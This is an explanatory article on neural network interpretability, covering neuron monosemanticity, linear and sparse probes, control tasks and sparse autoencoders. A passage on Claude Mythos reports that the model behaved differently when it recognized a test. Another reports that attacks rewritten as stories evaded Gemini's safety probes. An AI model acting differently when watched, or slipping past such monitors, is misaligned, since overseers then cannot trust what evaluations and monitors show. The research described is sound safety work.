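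The flames and pool tables are the best evidence for the V shape, since nobody would predict them from the label "cats and cars". The cat legs that Olah and colleagues listed fit the V shape less obviously. Cammarata has also qualified the claim. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the unit was a V-shape neuron and not a cat and car neuron. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

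A neuron that detects only V shapes should respond to a plain V on an empty background, but one that uses the shape to detect cats and cars might respond only when fur or metal is also present. Artificial drawings like those used for the curve detectors would be a good way to test which kind of neuron this is.

Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that he and Olah found in 2019 and that *Zoom In* presented as superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

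### Related meanings instead of arbitrary ones

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it extends from its first meaning to related ones, and from those to others. His main example is the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated things, "iy" and "do it yourself", because the link "diy" is easy to miss.

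Under superposition, two concepts share neurons only because they rarely occur together, so researchers can learn almost nothing about either concept from the grouping. The grouping is a clue to how the network works under recursive generalization, because there the concepts share a neuron when the network treats them as similar.

The two explanations also differ on what happens when a network has too few neurons. Superposition predicts that single neurons will combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts instead. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars.

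Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. In a second experiment, Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He now judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too. This is his strongest evidence against that explanation of InceptionV1, but it depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret, and findings from an image model may not apply to language models.

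For language models, he relies partly on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things until he examined them more closely. In one large model, a neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali text also turned out to involve "pr" when translated. Another neuron responded to the Titanic and seemed to respond to unrelated things as well. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it examined only earlier words.

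Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He says they found similar results in other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

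### What a neuron adds, as well as what makes it fire

Most of this evidence concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, also examined what neurons add to the residual stream. They interpreted each neuron's output weights with the J-lens, a tool that relates directions in the stream to words, and checked these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

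One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Its inputs alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an existing automated description of what activates it does not mention the name. Its activations are negative in these cases, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output weights.

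Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't include neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, for example with the opposite pole, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the meaning of a neuron's output depends on the layer that receives it. Earlier research had suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. If so, a researcher who had worked out what a neuron in layer 10 adds might have to work out its meaning again for layer 30. Shone and Dunlap found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers directly.

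Their third result, that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons with related meanings, fits this picture.

Even if every neuron in a network stood for one concept, the network could still have superposition in its residual stream. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so if its neurons stand for more than 1,600 concepts, their output directions cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. Cammarata's evidence is about whether a neuron has one meaning, so it does not rule out this kind of superposition.

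### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not one measure

News reports have put Cammarata's estimates next to the much lower figure from OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started. The three numbers measure different things:

| Result | Model | What the researchers examined | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 could predict the activations well enough from a written description |
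| about 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | a random sample of 500 neurons | the neuron had one main meaning |
| about 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | the pole had one main job, often with related offshoots |

The first two figures are for the same model, so the difference between them does not come from the neurons. Sampling error cannot explain it either, since for 500 neurons it is about four percentage points in each direction. The researchers had better tools in 2026, but they also asked an easier question. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, either because GPT-4 described it badly or because its weaker activations don't match the description. Scoring today's descriptions of GPT-2 XL with the 2023 method would show how much of the increase comes from better tools rather than the easier question.

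The 90% figure is for a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, independently of the neuron's other pole, then both poles have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated, so the share of neurons with a single meaning could be well below 90%.

All such percentages also depend on how weak an activation the researchers include. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to his associates and to MAGA hats. Similarly, the Titanic neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations makes both neurons look more specific to one concept. In small samples that he studied more closely, Cammarata judged from strong activations that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns that none of these figures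 should be treated as precise, and says he included an overall number because early readers felt lost without one.

A still lower result came in 2023, when Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on yet another scale, a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Mowshowitz calls the new work solid and meaningful but warns that going from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like rise.

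### How broad can one meaning be?

Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look to him as if they have more than one meaning.

Almost any two things have something in common, so a determined observer can nearly always find one description that covers both. "Adds the name John" precisely describes what Shone and Dunlap's neuron does, but a computer program and an evangelist are not one concept in the ordinary sense. A researcher who wants to predict the next word may count this as one meaning, but someone who wants to know whether the model is representing computer security would need to separate the program from the evangelist.

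Cammarata argues that human categories are the wrong standard. He suggests describing a neuron without groups of nouns, as he did when he replaced "cats and cars" with a shape. He thinks observers often call a neuron polysemantic mainly because they have not yet found a good explanation of it. He also thinks that exactly where one draws the line matters little, and that it is more important to ask why certain things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues, in the companion paper to his essay, agree that the label depends on what counts as one concept. They therefore classify neurons mainly by their role in the network's calculations, and still find some that are genuinely polysemantic.

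Testing a description on new images offers some protection against descriptions that are too broad. If "V shapes" is the right description, someone who has never seen the neuron's activations should be able to use it to predict which new images will activate the neuron. A description stretched to cover every known example will tend to fail this test, either because it is too vague to predict anything or because it predicts activity that does not occur.

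Another weakness of the essay is that it relies on good examples rather than a rigorous evaluation. Cammarata chose which neurons to describe in detail, so readers cannot tell from these examples how often similar efforts failed. A stricter study would select neurons at random, define in advance what counts as one meaning, and include random combinations of neurons to see how often people or AI tools find a convincing theme where there is none. The companion paper does some of this, including a comparison with random directions, but on a different Qwen model from the one in the audit.

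Goodfire, where Cammarata and the companion paper's other four authors work, sells interpretability products, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that neural networks are readable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. But Cammarata is arguing against his own best-known work, and Shone and Dunlap reached a broadly similar view of neurons at a different company.

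Single neurons can be useful even without agreement on what counts as one meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the stream, then tested them on practical tasks. Adding a neuron's output weights to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

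## What can a probe read from many neurons at once?

Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons without labelled examples. Researchers who have such examples can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the recorded activations of thousands of neurons and predicts one chosen property, such as whether a text is in French. The training program works out how to combine the neurons and doesn't change the language model.

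### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it isn't, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. These can be the activations of the neurons or the numbers in the residual stream. The researcher usually takes them from one token or averages them over the text. Call the resulting list h. The simplest design, the linear probe, computes:

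p = σ(w · h + b)

The list w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so p is the probe's estimate of the chance that the text is French.

Suppose h contains only the activations of three neurons, and the researcher has six texts:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
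| French | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |
| French | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |
| French | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.12 |

No single neuron separates the French texts from the others. Neuron 1, for example, has an activation of 2 in two French texts and in one non-French text. Pairs of neurons don't separate them either, since neurons 1 and 2 have the same activations in the first French text as in the first non-French one. But the three activations always add up to 5 in the French texts and 3 in the others. With a weight of 2 for each neuron and b = −8, the probe computes 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 for French texts and 2 × 3 − 8 = −2 for the others, which σ turns into 0.88 and 0.12.

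Training finds such weights in small steps. It starts with w and b at zero, so p is 0.5 for every text. For each text with label y, it adds (y − p) × h, multiplied by a small constant, to w, and (y − p), multiplied by the same constant, to b. In the first round, the French texts raise the weight of neuron 1 by 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 2) = 2.5 times the constant, and the others lower it by 0.5 × (2 + 0 + 1) = 1.5 times the constant, so the weight rises overall. Repeating this many times brings the estimates closer to the labels.

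For one layer of GPT-2 XL, the program sets only 6,401 numbers, one weight per neuron plus b, and it uses every labelled text to set all of them. It does this without examining combinations of neurons one at a time.

With that many adjustable numbers, however, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on 6,401 examples or fewer. Researchers therefore test it on held-out examples, which are left out of training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary runs of a language model from runs in which the researchers had overwritten part of the residual stream. Each probe was trained on only 144 lists of activations, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in each list, so a perfect score on those 144 would mean little. But at two later layers, the probes also classified all 48 held-out lists correctly.

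### What a weighted sum misses

In a linear probe, each neuron contributes its weight times its activation, whatever the other neurons are doing. That rules out codes such as XOR, where the meaning of neuron A depends on neuron B. Let each neuron be 1 when on and 0 when off. The probe's sum should be positive when exactly one neuron is on:

w_A + b > 0 and w_B + b > 0, which together give w_A + w_B + 2b > 0

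It should be negative when both are off or both are on:

b < 0 and w_A + w_B + b < 0, which together give w_A + w_B + 2b < 0

No weights can satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right.

More flexible probes can read such codes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which used probes to detect sabotage and deception, also tested a small MLP with 256 hidden units and a design that accounts for how activations vary together across tokens. Other researchers give the probe features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into parts) instead of raw activations.

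A more flexible probe is sometimes unnecessary because the model already computes the property. If one of the model's neurons computes the XOR of A and B, a linear probe on that neuron's layer can read the result. A linear probe may therefore find a property in a later layer that it could not find in an earlier one.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to measure how easily a category can be read from each layer of a network. They tested ResNet-50, an image model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw image got 99% of held-out photographs wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last stage they probed. The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the image itself, because they compute everything from it, but they make the category easier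 to extract with a weighted sum.

In one of their experiments, on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the layers reduced the error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained. Random calculations can make a property easier to read, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the model learned the property. A probe on an untrained copy of the same network provides a baseline.

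### How many neurons does a property need?

An ordinary probe can spread its weights over the whole layer, so it doesn't show whether the property needs thousands of neurons or just one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this with sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons. They reduced k from 256 to 1 and measured how much accuracy the probe lost. They tested more than 100 properties in seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

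Limiting a probe to k neurons again raises the problem of how many combinations there are. A layer of 6,400 neurons has about 44 billion sets of three, and finding the best set is NP-hard in general. Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then used a search method that provably finds the best set among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated.

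Gurnee and colleagues found a real version of the three-neuron table. In an early layer of a model with a billion weights, three neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They presented this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

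In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons were often enough to identify French text or code in the programming language Go. Larger models tended to need fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but about the same number for parts of speech.

If a probe does badly with one neuron but well with three, superposition is only one possible reason. A probe for living female footballers might instead combine a neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a single clear meaning. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what else activates each neuron.

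The choice of neurons can also be unstable, because two neurons that carry nearly the same information can replace each other. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) deals with this by repeating the selection 15 times with different random settings and data splits, and keeping only the neurons selected at least 12 times.

### The labels decide what a probe finds

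A probe finds neurons that separate its labelled examples, but those neurons may not represent the feature the researcher had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the contrasting examples are people in other professions, a neuron that responds to political topics in general will separate the two groups. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will do so.

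In one experiment, a neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of titles a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. But paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. Nearly all the negative examples were random non-title words, so section titles were too rare to affect the score.

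Such confusions are hard to remove completely. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for the neurons that make models refuse harmful requests. A probe trained to separate harmful from safe requests might just learn to recognise weapons, so the researchers labelled each request by whether the model refused it. However, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused and safe ones that it answered, so the content still separates the two groups and the probe could still have learned it. The researchers' later interventions on the candidate neurons therefore matter more than the probe's score.

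A probe also won't reveal a property that nobody thought to label. For example, researchers won't train a probe for the combination of pointed objects and socks unless they suspect that the model represents it.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Even with good labels, a probe may compute something that the model hasn't. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. If the activations merely identify the word, a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

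Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They trained one probe on the real labels and another of the same design on the random ones, and defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

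They tested the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate, but the large MLP can memorise random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity there was higher, at 31.4.

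The control task has weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random labels and was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the property.

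Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs where it must answer immediately, and trains probes to predict which copies will help. Copies from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

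### Readable information may not be used

A selective probe still shows only that the information is there. Suppose the model stores a property along one direction in the residual stream, and the weights of every later stage are at right angles to that direction. A probe could read the property perfectly, even though that information would have no effect on what the model does next.

Removing the information is the usual way to check. For a single neuron, researchers set the activation to zero. For a probe's direction w, they can subtract the part of h that lies along it:

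h′ = h − ((w · h) / |w|²) × w

Now w · h′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives them all the same score. If the model's behaviour changes, and removing random directions of similar strength changes it less, the model was probably using the information.

Gurnee and colleagues set French neurons to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted French text. Switching off one neuron raised the error measure by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Predictions for other kinds of text barely changed. This shows that the models used these neurons, though the largest model depended very little on any one of them.

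A small effect can also be misleading if other neurons act as backups. The study of refusal neurons checks for backups by removing the neurons already found and searching again.

Astral Codex Ten describes a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 8–17% of cases, a linear probe indicated evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognized the situation as a test. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with this awareness, the model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. The increase in cooperation suggests that the model was using the information the probe detected. But Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it, because the model may represent the concept in several directions.

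A probe can also read information that the model cannot report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) inserts one of nine sentences into a model's internal activity, then compares a probe's guess about which sentence was inserted with the model's own answer. If the model answers wrongly, the probe helps to show whether the information was missing or the model failed to report it.

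### New kinds of input

Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a probe will do on other texts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on four sets of questions. The best had a median AUC of only 0.661. Several other directions, derived from contrasting examples, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. One of these reached 0.931 on one set of questions and would have looked excellent if tested only there, but it did worse than chance on another set. These results are a reason to treat any single percentage for evaluation awareness with caution, although the Mythos figures came from different probes.

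The problem matters most for companies that use probes to monitor their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and has since deployed in Gemini. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes when it processes a request, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to check the text.

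Their basic linear probe averages its scores for each token. It missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging probably explains most of the failure. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

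Taking the highest score from any part of the text solves this problem but creates another, because a very long text has many chances to produce a high score by accident:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
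| Selected probe, highest score in a 10-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to check the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The selected probe is nonlinear. It processes each token with a small MLP and learns which tokens in a window to weight most. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter inputs because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Attackers can still evade the selected probe. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. On a weighted average of all the tests, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, the probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. When Flash handled only the 8% of requests on which the probe's output was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

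Such a second check is valuable because attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

The way a company runs its model can also affect a probe's result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small rounding differences between computer set-ups are harmless when a probe reads the user's prompt. But they can change which words the model writes, so a probe that reads the model's output may give a different result for the same request.

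### Do activations add anything to the text?

A probe that detects harmful requests might only be picking up what a careful reader could see in the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore compares monitors that use the visible text, the activations or both. The comparison is fair only if the text monitor is strong, so in some of the tests the text monitor includes predictions from a language model with 14 billion weights.

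In Shone and Dunlap's results on harmful text, single neurons beat keyword search, so their activations contained more than the presence of particular words. But keyword search is a weak baseline, and a language model reading the same text might have matched the neurons. Trained classifiers usually do better, as one would expect if the useful information is spread over many neurons and the labels help to weight them.

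A probe needs labeled examples to learn from, and there may be none for a danger that nobody has seen yet. Researchers can still look for neurons whose descriptions seem relevant, as Shone and Dunlap did.

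## Can joint activity be split into separate features?

A program can also search recorded activations for patterns without using labels. It looks for a long list of features that lets it rebuild each row of the recording from only a few of them. People or AI models then examine the texts on which each feature is active to work out what it responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the search for such parts decomposition and describes it as the first step in reverse engineering a network, before describing the parts and testing the descriptions.

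Principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the AlexNet comparison, also need no labels. But they cannot outnumber the neurons and must all be at right angles to each other, so they could not recover overlapping features such as the five in the pentagon.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers now use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the recorded activations of the first. Let x be the list of activations in one layer at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of feature strengths:

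f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Each feature i has its own list of weights, e_i, and its own constant, c_i, while all features share the list of constants b. The ReLU step sets f_i to zero when the feature is absent. Each feature is much like a linear probe, except that nobody specifies what it should detect.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

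x′ = b + Σ f_i × d_i

The direction d_i has one number per neuron and a total length of 1. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to reduce the average of:

L = |x − x′|² + λ × Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight, λ, is chosen by researchers. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations perfectly by copying each neuron's positive and negative values into two separate features, and researchers would learn nothing from the result. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i long.

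The pentagon shows what the penalty does. Suppose the two recorded numbers are (0.31, 0.95), which is the direction of feature B, and that the autoencoder has already learned the five directions. Let each e_i be 1.4 times d_i, each c_i be −0.45, and b be zero:

| Feature | Encoder's sum | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 × 0.31 − 0.45 = −0.02 | 0 |
| B | 1.4 × 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
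| C | 1.4 × 0.31 − 0.45 = −0.02 | 0 |
| D | 1.4 × (−0.81) − 0.45 = −1.58 | 0 |
| E | 1.4 × (−0.81) − 0.45 = −1.58 | 0 |

The decoder returns 0.95 × (0.31, 0.95), or about (0.29, 0.90). The error is 0.05² = 0.0025. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so L is 0.0975. The autoencoder could have rebuilt the activations exactly as 1.62 × A + 1.62 × C. The error would be zero, but the penalty, and therefore L, would be 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.324, so training favours the answer with one feature.

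That preference can also cause mistakes. If A and C really were both present, this autoencoder would output B alone, just as the toy network did. The penalty also lowers B's strength from 1 to 0.95, an effect called shrinkage, because the slightly lower strength reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

Finding the sparsest combination of features for a given x is another NP-hard problem, so the encoder instead estimates the combination in a single pass. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this design in *Towards Monosemanticity* partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the language model could not read. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to read features.

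Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Batch top-k applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged. All three avoid the shrinkage the penalty causes, and at the same sparsity they usually rebuild activations more accurately. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful.

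### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and most closely studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its strength was above 5. The neuron whose activity matched the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part, so someone who labelled the 512 neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

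To test the feature's effect, the researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at the highest strength they had observed. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count. The autoencoder had learned only from the model's activations, not its output, so this was independent evidence that the feature represents Arabic script.

One of the researchers rated a mixed sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale, while the median neuron scored 0. Features were also more consistent than neurons across models. When the team trained a second language model from a different random start, the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart there, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

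A one-layer model is far simpler than a commercial one. In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three autoencoders:

| Features in the list | Share that were dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
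| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

A dead feature was not active on any of 10 million tokens. Some dead features may represent something very rare, but most of the extra capacity in the longest list was probably wasted. In all three lists, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average.

The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, and for photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up, and this version kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge.

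Like the strong pushes in the *Neuron Persona Library*, this test shows what one direction can do when it is far stronger than in ordinary text, but not that "Golden Gate Bridge" correctly describes the feature's ordinary activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects that most text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves found that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The same disagreement arises over Cammarata's neuron for Donald Trump, and using an autoencoder doesn't remove it.

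### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the features captured everything in a layer, the model would work as before when x was replaced with x′. Bricken and colleagues made this replacement and measured how much worse the model predicted text, then did the same with the whole MLP layer set to zero. By this comparison, 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and 32 times as many (131,072) preserved 94.5%. The researchers expect each further gain to take more and more features.

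These percentages are generous because they use setting a whole layer to zero as the baseline, and that does great damage. A stricter measure converts the loss of accuracy into an equivalent loss of training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's result for an autoencoder with 16 million features. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as it would have with 10% of its training.

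For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. This remainder isn't just noise, because adding it back to x′ restores the model's full performance. The remainder may consist of many rare features that the autoencoder didn't learn, or of structure that no short list of directions can describe. A search for a dangerous combination like Nanda's pointed objects and socks might miss it because it is in this remainder.

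### How features split and absorb one another

Giving an autoencoder more features also changes the features themselves, because one feature can become several. This is called feature splitting. The smallest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained had 512 features, one of which responded to Base64 code. Three did so in the autoencoder with 4,096 features, and many more in the one with 16,384.

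Splitting can be helpful, as in an example Barez and colleagues imagine, where a feature for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it can also produce narrow features that each respond to one word in one kind of text. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every training example, and would then have memorised the recording instead of finding patterns in it. Bricken and colleagues are less worried about splitting. If a short list gives broad features and a long one gives their finer divisions, a researcher can use the short list as a summary and doesn't need to know the correct number of features.

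That view works less well when a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some tokens. Suppose the token "short" adds two features to the activations, "starts with S" and "short", each with a strength of 1 and with directions at right angles. Using both adds 2 to the sum that λ multiplies. But if the autoencoder tilts the direction of "short" halfway towards "starts with S", a single feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, rebuilds the same activations. The penalty is therefore lower for the tilted version, which leaves "starts with S" at zero even though the word starts with S.

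Researchers call this absorption. It makes a feature untrustworthy as a detector, because the feature's description seems right on every text where it is active, and those texts don't include the cases it misses. Researchers can find these cases by training a probe for the same property and looking for words where the probe is active but the feature isn't, but this requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

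### Whether two runs find the same features

If the activations had one correct decomposition and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same recording should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. A program then paired the features of two autoencoders. A pair counted as shared if the two features' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

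Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small open model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had convincing descriptions, so a single training run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Autoencoders with the original penalty agreed more than top-k ones did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

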